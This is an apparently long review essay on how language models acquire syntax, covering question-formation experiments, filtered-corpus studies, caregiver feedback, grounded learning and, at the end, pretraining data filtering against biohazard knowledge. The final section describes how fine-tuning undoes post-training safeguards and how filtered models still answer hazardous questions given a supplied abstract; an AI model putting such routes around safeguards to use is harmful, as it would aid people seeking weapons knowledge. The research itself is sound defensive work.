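Experimenters test whether a model prefers the linear or the hierarchical rule by training it on text that fits both. Most later studies use the version from *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), which builds on earlier work by Frank and Mathis. McCoy and colleagues generated sentences from a 75-word vocabulary and trained networks to copy a statement or turn it into a yes/no question, depending on a marker at the end.

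| Statement | Copying | Forming a question |
|---|---|---|
| "The newts do see my yak" | In training | In training |
| "The newts do see my yak who does fly" | In training | In training |
| "The newts who don't fly do see my yak" | In training | Only in the test |

In the top two rows, the first auxiliary belongs to the main clause, so the linear and hierarchical rules produce the same question. In the bottom row, the hierarchical rule produces "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" and the linear rule produces "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" The first word distinguishes the two questions, so the score is the share of test questions that begin with the main clause's auxiliary.

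McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each network design on the same text, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory than Elman's, had median scores of 5% or less for following the hierarchical rule, so they almost always followed the linear one. A related design, the GRU, scored 78% with one method of looking back at the input and 17% with another. Scores for copies of a simpler network ranged from 17% to 90%. Only a network that received each sentence's phrase structure along with its words followed the hierarchical rule both here and on a second task, changing verbs from past to present. When the text fits both rules, the rule a network follows depends on details of its design and sometimes on chance.

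### What the model has to predict

Transformers, the type of network behind GPT and BERT, at first seemed to favour the linear rule. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) found that Transformers strongly favoured it, even though they did best on sentences like those in training.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced much of this to the training objective, which defines what the model has to predict. Earlier experimenters had trained models to produce the question from the statement, so only the words of the question counted towards the error. An ordinary language model also has to predict the statement. If the statement and its marker take up 11 tokens and the question takes up 10, the two errors are:

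$$L_{\text{question only}} = -\sum_{i=12}^{21} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) \qquad L_{\text{everything}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Transformers trained to predict whole sentences began about 75% of the test questions with the correct auxiliary, averaged over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%. None of the other four training objectives averaged more than 60% on this task at any model size. Ahuja and colleagues think phrase structure is useful for predicting whole sentences, even if a linear rule is enough to choose the first word of a question.

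The linear rule can survive inside a model that mostly follows the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of the attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, in a partly trained model that scored 30%. The model scored 100% with one selection of heads left on and 0% with another. They could still find both selections at the end of training. The same search failed in untrained networks, so the search wasn't creating the rules.

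They then added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000. The model now scored 100%, and when they searched through 128 settings, they found no selection of heads that followed the linear rule. The added examples apparently kept the linear rule from forming at all, whereas with only ambiguous text both rules formed and one came to dominate.

### Complex and varied sentences

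In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the questions in the training text the same and changed only the statements the model had to copy. Some statements were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". Others were right-branching, with the clause at the end.

The models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when the copied statements were all centre-embedded. None of 50 training runs learned it when the copied statements were all right-branching or when there were none. Every model scored 100% on new sentences of the ordinary kind, so a standard test would not have shown the difference.

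This is the clearest evidence that the choice of text can decide the rule. The statements determined how the model formed questions, even though none of them showed how to form one. Qin and colleagues attribute this to what a model needs in order to predict the verb in each kind of sentence. In a right-branching sentence, the verb comes straight after its subject, so the model can predict it from the neighbouring words. In a centre-embedded sentence, the model has to keep track of the subject across another clause, which is easier with some representation of phrase structure.

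When only 1% of the 50,000 copied statements were centre-embedded, the models consistently followed the linear rule. When none were, the models followed neither rule and scored about 25%, the same as guessing among the four auxiliaries.

When the mixture was more even, identical text led to different rules depending on the seed. Some runs never settled, and their scores swung up and down throughout training. Qin and colleagues measured this by the average change between one saved copy of the model and the next:

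$$\text{total variation} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} |\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}|$$

A run that goes from 0% to 100%, back to 0% and up to 100% again has a total variation of 100 points, while one that stays at 0%, then rises to 100% and stays there has a total variation of 33. On question formation, the stable runs all ended at either 100% or 0%, so an average can be misleading. Five runs at 100% and five at 0% have the same mean as ten runs at 50%.

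The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five structures among the centre-embedded statements, models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures similar to those they had seen. With five to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the models reliably learned the general rule. But variety also strengthened the linear rule when nearly all the statements were right-branching. Variety seems to determine whether a model forms a general rule, and complexity which rule it forms. This supports Padovani and colleagues' suspicion that repetitive text lets a model memorise, although this artificial language had only 72 words.

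### Child-directed speech and yes/no questions

Caregivers seldom put a clause between the subject and the verb, so CHILDES should be poor material for learning the hierarchical rule if the results from artificial languages also hold for natural language.

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained ten Transformers and ten LSTMs on 8.5 million words of North American CHILDES, leaving out what the children said. For statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", they compared the probabilities the models assigned to six possible questions. The table shows how often each type of question was the most probable.

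| Question | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" (correct) | 12% | 6% |
| "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?" | 14% | 21% |
| "Did the dog who seen a boy did try?" | 14% | 16% |
| "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" | 39% | 31% |
| "Has the dog who has seen a boy did try?" | 20% | 25% |
| "Has the dog who seen a boy did try?" (linear rule) | 1% | 1% |

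Both kinds of model chose the correct question less often than the 17% expected by chance. They tended to choose questions that begin with "has", the first auxiliary in the statement, so Yedetore and colleagues describe their behaviour as closer to the linear rule. But the models almost never chose the question that the linear rule produces, possibly because it contains "who seen", a sequence that hardly occurs in English. Usage-based researchers give the same explanation for why children rarely make this error.

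In a second experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs based on real questions from CHILDES. The models chose the right first word for almost all new questions of the same kind. When the linear and hierarchical rules gave different answers, the models more often chose the first auxiliary. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually chose the same word wherever it stood in the sentence, which follows neither rule.

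Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion about child-directed speech. They pretrained models to restore missing stretches of text, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on question formation, using 100,000 artificial examples adapted from McCoy and colleagues. The table gives the share of disambiguating test questions that began with the correct auxiliary.

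| Pretraining text | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 5 million | 73% |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and CHILDES | 105 million | 20% |
| Web pages | 100 million | 67% |
| Web pages and CHILDES | 105 million | 60% |

Models trained on Wikipedia needed a billion words to pass 50%, while models trained on Simple English Wikipedia needed 100 million. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had also suggested that this preference takes a lot of ordinary text. According to Mueller and Linzen's summary, the RoBERTa models in that study robustly preferred syntactic rules only after training on much more text than a person is likely to encounter.

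The comparison between CHILDES and Wikipedia has some weaknesses. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model only once, so they didn't measure how much the result depends on the pretraining seed. They also chose the pretraining length that gave the CHILDES models their best scores on these tasks, and used it for Wikipedia too. Still, CHILDES did better in all eight model designs they tried, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the result. The advantage may not extend to other rules. On turning active sentences into passives, the CHILDES model scored 98% or more, but so did every model in the table pretrained on at least 100 million words.

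### Why the two CHILDES studies differ

The studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because CHILDES could be better than Wikipedia for learning the hierarchical rule and still not be enough. Yedetore and colleagues tested whether CHILDES was enough, and did not train any models on Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen tested whether CHILDES worked better than other text.

Mueller and Linzen's CHILDES model usually followed the hierarchical rule, but Yedetore and colleagues' CHILDES models usually didn't. This may be because Mueller and Linzen pretrained their models and then fine-tuned them, while Yedetore and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. But in their second experiment, Yedetore and colleagues also trained some models on all of CHILDES before training them on questions. This made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the Transformers less so.

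The studies define success differently, which explains part of the gap. In the six-way test, a model has to give the highest probability to an entirely correct question, while Mueller and Linzen looked only at the first word. By that standard, the LSTMs in the six-way test would score 40% instead of 12%, and the Transformers 43% instead of 6%. Those figures are still well below 73%. The second experiment also scored models on the first word.

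The sentences used in fine-tuning are a more promising explanation. In McCoy and colleagues' artificial data, models copy many statements that have a clause between the subject and the verb. Qin and colleagues showed that such statements can lead a model to the hierarchical rule. Yedetore and colleagues used questions that people had asked children, and those questions rarely have a clause in that position. Depth probably matters too. Mueller and Linzen's best CHILDES model had eight layers in each of its two halves, and its score fell to 58% with four layers per half and 49% with two. Yedetore and colleagues' Transformers had four layers in all.

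None of this explains why CHILDES beat Wikipedia, because Mueller and Linzen fine-tuned all their models on the same examples. They suggest that a small vocabulary and short, clear sentences make the basic structure of English easier to learn. Another possibility is that the CHILDES models had seen far more questions. Web pages probably contain more questions than an encyclopedia, which would fit the much higher score of the web-page models at 100 million words. Adding CHILDES to Wikipedia didn't help, but CHILDES made up less than 5% of that mixture. Pretraining a model on CHILDES with the questions removed would help separate these explanations.

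### Removing the examples

Researchers can also delete every example of a construction from the training text, train a new model on the rest, and test whether it still handles the construction. If it does, it must have learned the construction from indirect evidence in other kinds of sentences.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun. Models trained on a modest amount of text learned the construction even when the text contained no examples of it. Related constructions in the text that also put "a" before a plural, such as "a few days", helped them learn it.

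Indirect evidence for grammatical rules seems to be common. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed direct examples of 15 grammatical phenomena, one at a time, from a Wikipedia corpus. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes the method, called filtered corpus training. For example, an experimenter can remove every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet", and then test whether a model trained on the remaining text still makes the verb agree with "keys". Filtering had little effect on grammaticality judgements in either kind of model tested. Some filters were narrow, however. The passive filter removed only passives containing words from the test, so the model could still learn the passive from other verbs.

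Speakers also have preferences that aren't strict rules. English allows both "gave the book to Mary" and "gave Mary the book", and the choice depends partly on the length of the phrases. Yao, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, found that models developed preferences based on length even when they had seen no sentences of either type. Direct examples still mattered, because the researchers could neutralise the usual preferences by changing the training text. Indirect evidence isn't always enough. Yao and colleagues cite research on word order in pairs such as "jelly and peanut butter", which found that models relied largely on memory and showed little sign of extending people's preferences to new pairs.

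These experiments show that indirect evidence exists, but they can test only the sources of it that a researcher thinks of. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for it without a hypothesis, using a method called influence functions. The method estimates how a model's error on a grammar test, $f$, would change if sentence $i$ were missing from the training text:

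$$f(\hat{\theta}_{-i}) - f(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the trained weights, $\hat{\theta}_{-i}$ is the weights trained without that sentence, and $N$ is the number of sentences. The gradient for the sentence is $g_i$, and the gradient for the test is $q$. The matrix $H$ describes how the training error curves around the current weights. A sentence has a large influence when learning it also improves the model's grammar on the test.

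For each of the same 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues set aside the direct examples, deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 points more than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and the extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points. Deleting the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

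One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has no relative clause, but it helped with test sentences in which a relative clause separates "themselves" from its subject. Indirect evidence often shared part of a construction's structure in this way. Across 11 phenomena, indirect evidence met the structural conditions for a direct example at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

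The largest losses were generally on phenomena that the models had already barely learned. Dai and colleagues also chose the sentences using test pairs built from the same templates as the final test, so some of the loss may be specific to those templates. They didn't check by hand whether their filters had missed direct examples.

Even so, the removal experiments show that it would be hard to keep a model from learning a rule by filtering its text. After examples of the rule are deleted, the remaining text often contains enough indirect evidence for a model to learn it. Finding that evidence required a model already trained on the unfiltered corpus, and removing the evidence usually weakened the rule without eliminating it. The typical loss was 12 points, which would lower a score of 90% to 78%.

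### Child-like text and Wikipedia on four phenomena

Yang and colleagues, in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, combined both approaches by comparing kinds of text and removing direct examples. Their test, PoSH-Bench, covers four phenomena from the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument:

- Yes/no questions whose subject contains a relative clause.
- Islands, the parts of a sentence that a question word can't ask about. For example, "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
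- Reflexives, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", where "himself" would be wrong.
- "Wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The researchers trained models on Wikipedia and on a child-like mixture of transcribed speech and simple writing. They also made a version of the mixture without direct examples of the rules for questions and reflexives. These are the scores of Transformers trained on 50 million words. Guessing would score 50%.

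| Phenomenon | Child-like text, examples removed | Child-like text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 53.8% | 54.1% | 58.7% |
| Islands | 72.2% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| Reflexives | 65.1% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| "Wanna" | 84.9% | 75.2% | 51.4% |
| Average | 69.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% |

Child-like text has the higher average only because of "wanna", which appears in about one in 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. On the other three phenomena, the averages are 64% for the unfiltered child-like text and 65% for Wikipedia. At 100 million words, child-like text leads by 69% to 66% on those three, mostly because of reflexives.

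In Yang and colleagues' tests, both Transformers and LSTMs scored higher on yes/no questions when trained on Wikipedia than when trained on child-like text, at every corpus size. With child-like text, the Transformers' accuracy fell slightly, from 55% at 10 million words to 52% at 100 million. These scores contradict Yang and colleagues' conclusion that child-like text is also better for learning yes/no questions.

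Mueller and Linzen found that models pretrained on CHILDES formed questions far better than models pretrained on Wikipedia, but they fine-tuned the models on the task before testing them. The two studies' results would be compatible if pretraining on child-directed speech makes the hierarchical rule easier to learn later but doesn't teach the rule itself. This is only a possibility, because the studies also used different texts and models.

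Removing the direct examples, which were already very rare, had no consistent effect. The filters for questions and reflexives removed 0.22% and 0.07% of sentences in the largest child-like corpus. We can't conclude much about indirect evidence from the result for questions, because a model that scores 54% with the examples has hardly learned the rule, so removing them could hardly lower its score. The comparison also seems noisy. The filters didn't target "wanna", yet after filtering, Transformers scored 9 to 13 points higher on it and LSTMs scored 4 to 9 points lower.

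The average score for reflexives also hides poor results on one type of sentence. Transformers trained on 50 million words of child-like text scored 83% on sentences like the one about the boy and the girl, but only 41% on sentences such as "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". Models trained on Wikipedia had almost the same two scores. The nearby word "girl" seems to have caused the errors in both cases, and neither kind of text produced a dependable rule about phrase structure.

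Much larger models do well on all four phenomena. When asked which of two sentences was grammatical, GPT-5.4 scored more than 90% on every sentence type. Children also need fewer words than these small models. In an earlier study of reflexives, children's accuracy rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at six. The Transformers reached only 73% after 100 million words, though the tasks differed.

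Yang and colleagues also tried changing the model. One version relied mostly on nearby words early in training and gradually took in more context, following the "less is more" hypothesis. This improved its scores on general grammar tests such as BLiMP and Zorro, but the effect on the four phenomena was smaller and less consistent. Performance on islands improved when the researchers combined the limit on context with brief pretraining on sequences of nested brackets, which have hierarchical structure but contain no English.

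## What do caregivers provide that a fixed corpus does not?

Nearly all the models described so far learned from text that was fixed before training began, without a caregiver's replies or a shared setting. If children learn mainly from those replies and that setting, a transcript leaves out most of what makes child-directed speech useful, which would explain why models gain so little from it. There is good evidence that back-and-forth interaction helps infants learn speech sounds, but much less that it helps children learn grammar. When researchers have given models feedback, the improvement has mostly been in whatever the feedback rewarded.

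### Live speakers and recordings

Young babies can hear the differences between speech sounds in any language, but by their first birthday they are much worse at foreign ones. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether American nine-month-olds could regain the ability to hear a Mandarin distinction. Some infants attended 12 sessions of 25 minutes, in which a Mandarin speaker read children's books and played with toys. The speakers used child-directed speech, made eye contact and called the infants by name. A control group had the same sessions in English. Other infants saw the same Mandarin speakers and materials on video, or heard only the soundtrack.

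In the test, infants heard a Mandarin syllable repeated, with occasional changes to a similar one. An infant who turned when the syllable changed saw a mechanical toy. The score averaged how often the infant turned when the syllable changed and how often the infant didn't turn when it stayed the same, so an infant who turned every time would score 50%.

| Sessions | Infants who finished (of 16) | Mandarin syllables heard | Attention (1 to 5) | Score |
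|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 | 33,120 | 3.5 | 65.7% |
| Live English | 11 | None | 3.6 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin video | 15 | 49,866 | 2.8 | Not significantly different from live English |
| Mandarin soundtrack | 13 | 49,866 | 1.5 | Not significantly different from live English |

The infants who met a Mandarin speaker made the distinction about as well as infants raised in Taiwan. Those who were given recordings heard 50% more Mandarin but showed no sign of learning it. This supports the idea that a caregiver provides something a recording doesn't.

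The experiment doesn't show what the live speaker provided that the recordings didn't. Infants paid less attention to the recordings, so a live speaker may have helped just by being more interesting. Infants also weren't randomly assigned to a live speaker or a recording, because Kuhl and colleagues ran these as separate experiments. Six of the 16 infants in the live Mandarin group dropped out, compared with four of the 32 who had recordings, and the ones who stayed may have been better listeners. Kuhl and colleagues cite research on songbirds which suggests that taking part can matter even without company. Young birds learned songs from recordings when they could press a key to play them.

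### Timing and turns

A contingent reply is one that depends on what the child has just done. Goldstein and Schwade isolated the effect of timing in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008). They told mothers of infants aged nine and a half months to make particular sounds, either in response to the infant's babbling or at unrelated moments. Infants whose mothers responded to their babbling soon began to use the sound patterns in their mothers' speech, but the other infants did not.

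The infants who changed their babbling picked up the form of their mothers' sounds without copying them, much as a baby might answer "ba" with "da", so they had generalised a pattern. This is better evidence that exchange matters than the Mandarin study, because a mother was present in both conditions and only the timing was meant to differ. A fixed corpus can't provide this timing, because its text doesn't depend on when the learner speaks. But the change was in babbling over a short period, and grammar may not depend on timing in the same way.

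Evidence about older children is correlational. *Beyond the 30-Million-Word Gap* (Romeo, Leonard and colleagues, 2018) recorded 36 children aged four to six at home over a weekend. A conversational turn meant that an adult and the child spoke one after the other, no more than five seconds apart. In each child's busiest hour, the number of turns correlated at 0.51 with language test scores, compared with 0.36 for the number of adult words.

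Romeo and colleagues also scanned the children's brains while they listened to stories. Children who had taken more conversational turns showed more activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language. The relation held after the researchers controlled for social class, IQ and how much the adult and child each spoke.

This fits the idea that conversation helps more than hearing words does. But with only 36 children, the difference between correlations of 0.51 and 0.36 could easily be due to chance. Talkative children may also draw adults into more conversational turns, so the coaching trials are still better evidence of causation.

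### Conversation as training text

A transcript still preserves part of an exchange if the experimenter keeps the child's lines. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn from that part. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of CHILDES, arranged in groups of three consecutive turns with the speakers labelled, so each example showed how one person responded to another.

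In their own test, the researchers gave the model something a caregiver had said and two possible replies, the child's real one and another child utterance chosen at random. The two replies were equally long, and the researchers excluded pairs in which the child repeated the caregiver's words. The model chose the real reply 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a baseline model trained on the full BabyLM corpus. On BLiMP, however, it scored 56% and the baseline scored 72%.

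Keeping conversations intact helped the model learn what people say in reply, but there is no sign that it helped with grammar. The comparison doesn't show that dialogue hurts grammar either, because the baseline's corpus was ten times larger and much more varied. A better control would be a model trained on the same CHILDES turns in shuffled order. When Feng and colleagues shuffled utterances within CHILDES conversations, grammar scores fell only slightly.

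Padovani and colleagues then trained the model further to prefer suitable replies. Training on 18,000 pairs of real and random replies raised its score on their test to 68%. The score hardly moved when another language model wrote the suitable replies, so real children's replies apparently contained something the imitations lacked. Neither version's BLiMP score improved.

### Scores from a teacher

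A model trained on dialogue still learns only from conversations it took no part in. In 2025 the BabyLM Challenge added an interaction track, in which a student model could learn from a larger teacher model's responses to its own output. Charpentier and colleagues let the teacher give scores, make corrections or write new text, but not share its internal states or probabilities. The student could receive up to 100 million words, the challenge's usual limit, and separately write up to 100 million.

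Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, won the track by having the student tell stories. After ordinary pretraining, the student continued the same fairy-tale opening over and over. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gave each story 0 to 3 points for readability, for coherence and for creativity. The student learned by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever has earned a high reward. Leaving out a term that kept the student close to its original behaviour, the reward was:

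$$R = \frac{1}{1.4}\left[\frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3}{9} + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{story length}}{\text{maximum length}}\right]$$

Length could therefore earn up to 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of the maximum.

A student pretrained on 90 million words told better stories after this feedback than one pretrained on 500 million words without it. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that a million words of interaction helped as much as 410 million words of ordinary pretraining. This is a large gain in learning speed, but it applies only to stories, and the same teacher supplied the rewards and judged the improvement. The million words also include only those the student received. The student practised on 331,200 stories of its own, each up to 100 tokens long, for a total of up to 33 million tokens.

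Feedback had little effect on most other tests. The student with the most pretraining got better at keeping track of objects in a passage (from 30.3% to 33.1%), which is useful in a story, but its grammar scores barely changed. A student pretrained on only 20 million words wrote longer stories, but they still scored almost zero, so the feedback gave it little to learn from.

Models in the text-only tracks generally scored higher, but the comparison is a poor test of interaction because the best text-only models had a different design.

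| Model | Interaction | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, best version | None | 43.5 |
| Mayer Martins and colleagues' GPT-2 | Teacher scores stories | 37.6 |
| Organisers' GPT-2 | Teacher corrects the student's text | 37.3 |
| Organisers' GPT-2 | None | 36.2 |

The two GPT-2 models trained with interaction scored about one point higher than the other GPT-2 models, but their training also differed in other ways, so the gap could easily have another cause. The choice of model mattered far more. For 2026, Choshen and colleagues merged the interaction track into the text-only tracks.

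### Rewards for being understood

Children often talk to ask for a biscuit or to get someone to look at a dog, and they succeed if the listener understands. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a game for two models. The speaker reads a passage and summarises it. The listener, which has not seen the passage, uses the summary to answer a question about it. The speaker's reward depends on how closely the answer matches the correct one.

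A speaker could win by repeating the whole passage, so some versions of the game had a penalty for length:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{match} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{summary length}}{\text{passage length}}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. A summary in full sentences that is half as long as the passage and leads to a match of 0.8 scores 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. A clipped summary that is 30% as long as the passage and leads to a match of 0.7 scores higher, at 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20.

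The speakers learned to write this way. With a strong penalty for length, they dropped little words such as "the" and "of", much as toddlers do. With a penalty based on how improbable the summary was under the listener model, their sentences stayed closer to normal. No version improved the speakers' grammar. When Stöpler and colleagues used a speaker they had trained from scratch on a child-sized amount of text, the reward never rose and the output became nonsense.

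One reason is that a listener can often understand without grammar. In a preliminary test, removing the little words from the passages only slightly reduced the listener's ability to answer. Parents likewise understand "Mummy sock", so being understood may teach children little about grammar too. But the experiment was small, with main training runs of only 240 steps, and the pretrained speaker's BLiMP score was close to chance before they began.

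### Four kinds of caregiver feedback

Real caregivers' reactions might carry more information about grammar. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) compares four kinds of reaction: signals of whether the caregiver has understood, reuse of the child's sentence structure, closeness to the child's meaning, and warmth. It splits the signals of understanding into acknowledgements, such as "okay", and requests for clarification, such as "what?"

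For each kind, they trained a reward model on CHILDES to predict how a caregiver would react to a child's utterance. They then pretrained small language models on caregivers' speech and rewarded them for producing utterances that the reward model scored highly.

They measured reuse of structure by labelling each word with its part of speech and comparing neighbouring pairs of labels:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{number of different pairs in both utterances}}{\text{number of different pairs in the utterance with more}}$$

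If a child says "The dog runs", the pairs are article–noun and noun–verb. "The cat sleeps too" has both, plus verb–adverb, so the alignment is 2/3.

The table shows the estimated change in the share of the model's utterances that were grammatical, according to an automatic classifier.

| Rewarded utterances | After 1 million words of pretraining | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to have their structure reused | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
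| Unlikely to prompt a request for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Likely to get an acknowledgement | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Likely to get a warm reply | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Likely to get a reply close in meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Reuse of structure probably helps because adults are more likely to repeat a grammatical pattern. Replies close in meaning may do harm because adults often rephrase a child's mistakes. If a child says "He a lion", an adult might reply "Yes, he's a lion", and the reward model would then score the mistake as a success.

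These results show that caregivers' ordinary reactions contain usable information about grammar, even when nobody is correcting the child. It is less clear whether the models learned any new grammar, because none of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. A model can make fewer mistakes by keeping to sentences it already handles well, and the grammatical examples from the model rewarded for reused structure include short sentences such as "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". Liu and colleagues object that BLiMP and Zorro cover few of the mistakes children make. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that the models learned a general rule.

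The model also received only a number, not the caregiver's words, which may be the most informative part of a reply. A child who hears "Yes, he's a lion" gets the correct form when it is most useful.

### Learning from sight and language together

Transcripts also leave out the setting in which people speak. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) restored some of it by training a model on recordings from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model had 61 hours of video frames and the words people said at the time.

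It learned by contrast, adjusting itself so that each utterance matched its own frame better than other frames. If $s(u,v)$ is the similarity between the model's representations of utterance $u$ and frame $v$, the error for a matching pair is:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(u,v)/\tau}}{\sum_{v'} e^{s(u,v')/\tau}}$$

The sum covers all the frames under comparison, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the error. With four equally similar frames, the error is log 4, or about 1.39, and it approaches zero as the right frame's similarity rises above the others'. The model learned to link many words to the things they named, including examples it had not seen.

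Because one child's recordings might have been unusually helpful, Vong and Lake repeated the work in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) with all three children in the same collection, using automatic transcription to get about seven times as much data. Models trained on each child's recordings learned to link words to objects, though the results varied by child.

This supports the idea that the shared setting helps with word meanings, but it also shows that a learner can link some words to objects without interacting with anyone. Infants learned nothing measurable from Kuhl and colleagues' videos, but that study tested speech sounds, and infants, unlike a model, can lose interest in a screen. The head-camera recordings also depended on interaction, because the child chose where to look and the adults chose what to say partly in response.

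Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Objects Before Words*, however, that caregivers' speech in such recordings is sparse and that the object they name may be out of view or hidden among others. Their model follows candidate objects across a short stretch of video around each utterance instead of matching the words to a single frame.

These studies tested word meanings, so they provide little evidence on whether sight helps with grammar. Results from the BabyLM Challenge's track for images and text aren't encouraging. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the track beat the organisers' baselines. The only entry in 2025 didn't either. But much of the track's training text is picture captions, which are very different from a parent talking about the toy in a child's hand.

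### Is data selection closer to what a caregiver does?

Feedback changes how a model responds to its own output, but a caregiver can also change what the child hears next. The organisers of the interaction track had hoped for both, and their call for entries, *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), encouraged teams to adapt the teaching material to the student.

*Towards Interactive Language Modeling* (2021) describes an early design in which a teacher model selects sentences from an artificial language for a student model to train on. The student then takes an exam, and the teacher can use the average score to improve its selection. The student's progress thus affects the choice of text, as a child's progress affects a caregiver's speech.

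| Method | Does this learner's progress change the training? | Does the learner get a reply in words? |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus sorted by the child's age | No | No |
| Influence-driven curriculum | No, an earlier model supplies the ranking | No |
| Hiding the words the model finds hardest | Yes | No |
| Teacher that selects text after an exam | Yes | No |
| Teacher that scores stories | Yes | No, only a number |
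| Teacher that corrects the student's text | Yes | Yes |
| Caregiver | Yes | Yes |

Model-driven selection resembles a caregiver more than a fixed corpus does only if it adapts to the model being trained. Even then, it usually responds to an average over many examples, while a caregiver can respond within seconds to one misunderstood word. It may also have a different aim. One winning BabyLM entry concentrated on the words the model found hardest, whereas caregivers mostly keep to what a child can nearly manage.

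Correction by a teacher model comes closest to what caregivers provide, but a teacher such as Llama has learned from trillions of words. The student may therefore improve because the teacher's text is good, not because the teacher responds to it. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by saving everything the teacher wrote for one student and training a second, identical student on the saved text. Only the first student would receive the text in reply to its own mistakes. Testing both students on questions like the one about the smiling boy would also show whether a responsive teacher changes the rule a model learns, which none of these feedback experiments tested directly.

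## Can curating a corpus shape a model's knowledge and conduct?

Developers don't want a language model to help a user commit fraud or to know how to make a biological weapon. They usually deal with such risks in post-training, when they train the pretrained model further on examples of good behaviour. Later training can undo this, so some researchers have tried changing the pretraining text instead. They have removed or rewritten dangerous material, added descriptions of good conduct, and even added toxic text on purpose.

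### Removing hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They focused mainly on models that anyone can download, since users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of either ordinary or filtered text.

Their software first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, which removed 8% to 9% of the text. In another, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it labeled harmless.

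The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they presented each answer separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them, much as grammar researchers compare sentences. The filtered models scored at chance on this second test, with no apparent loss of knowledge in other subjects.

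The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo post-training safeguards. An attacker could train for longer, but might struggle to find enough suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data in both stages of pretraining for their main models, so those results don't show whether the timing of the filtering matters.

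The filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous topics when each question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer, because they had learned to read scientific prose from the rest of the corpus. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped them from using the abstracts in this way. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a passage containing the answer.

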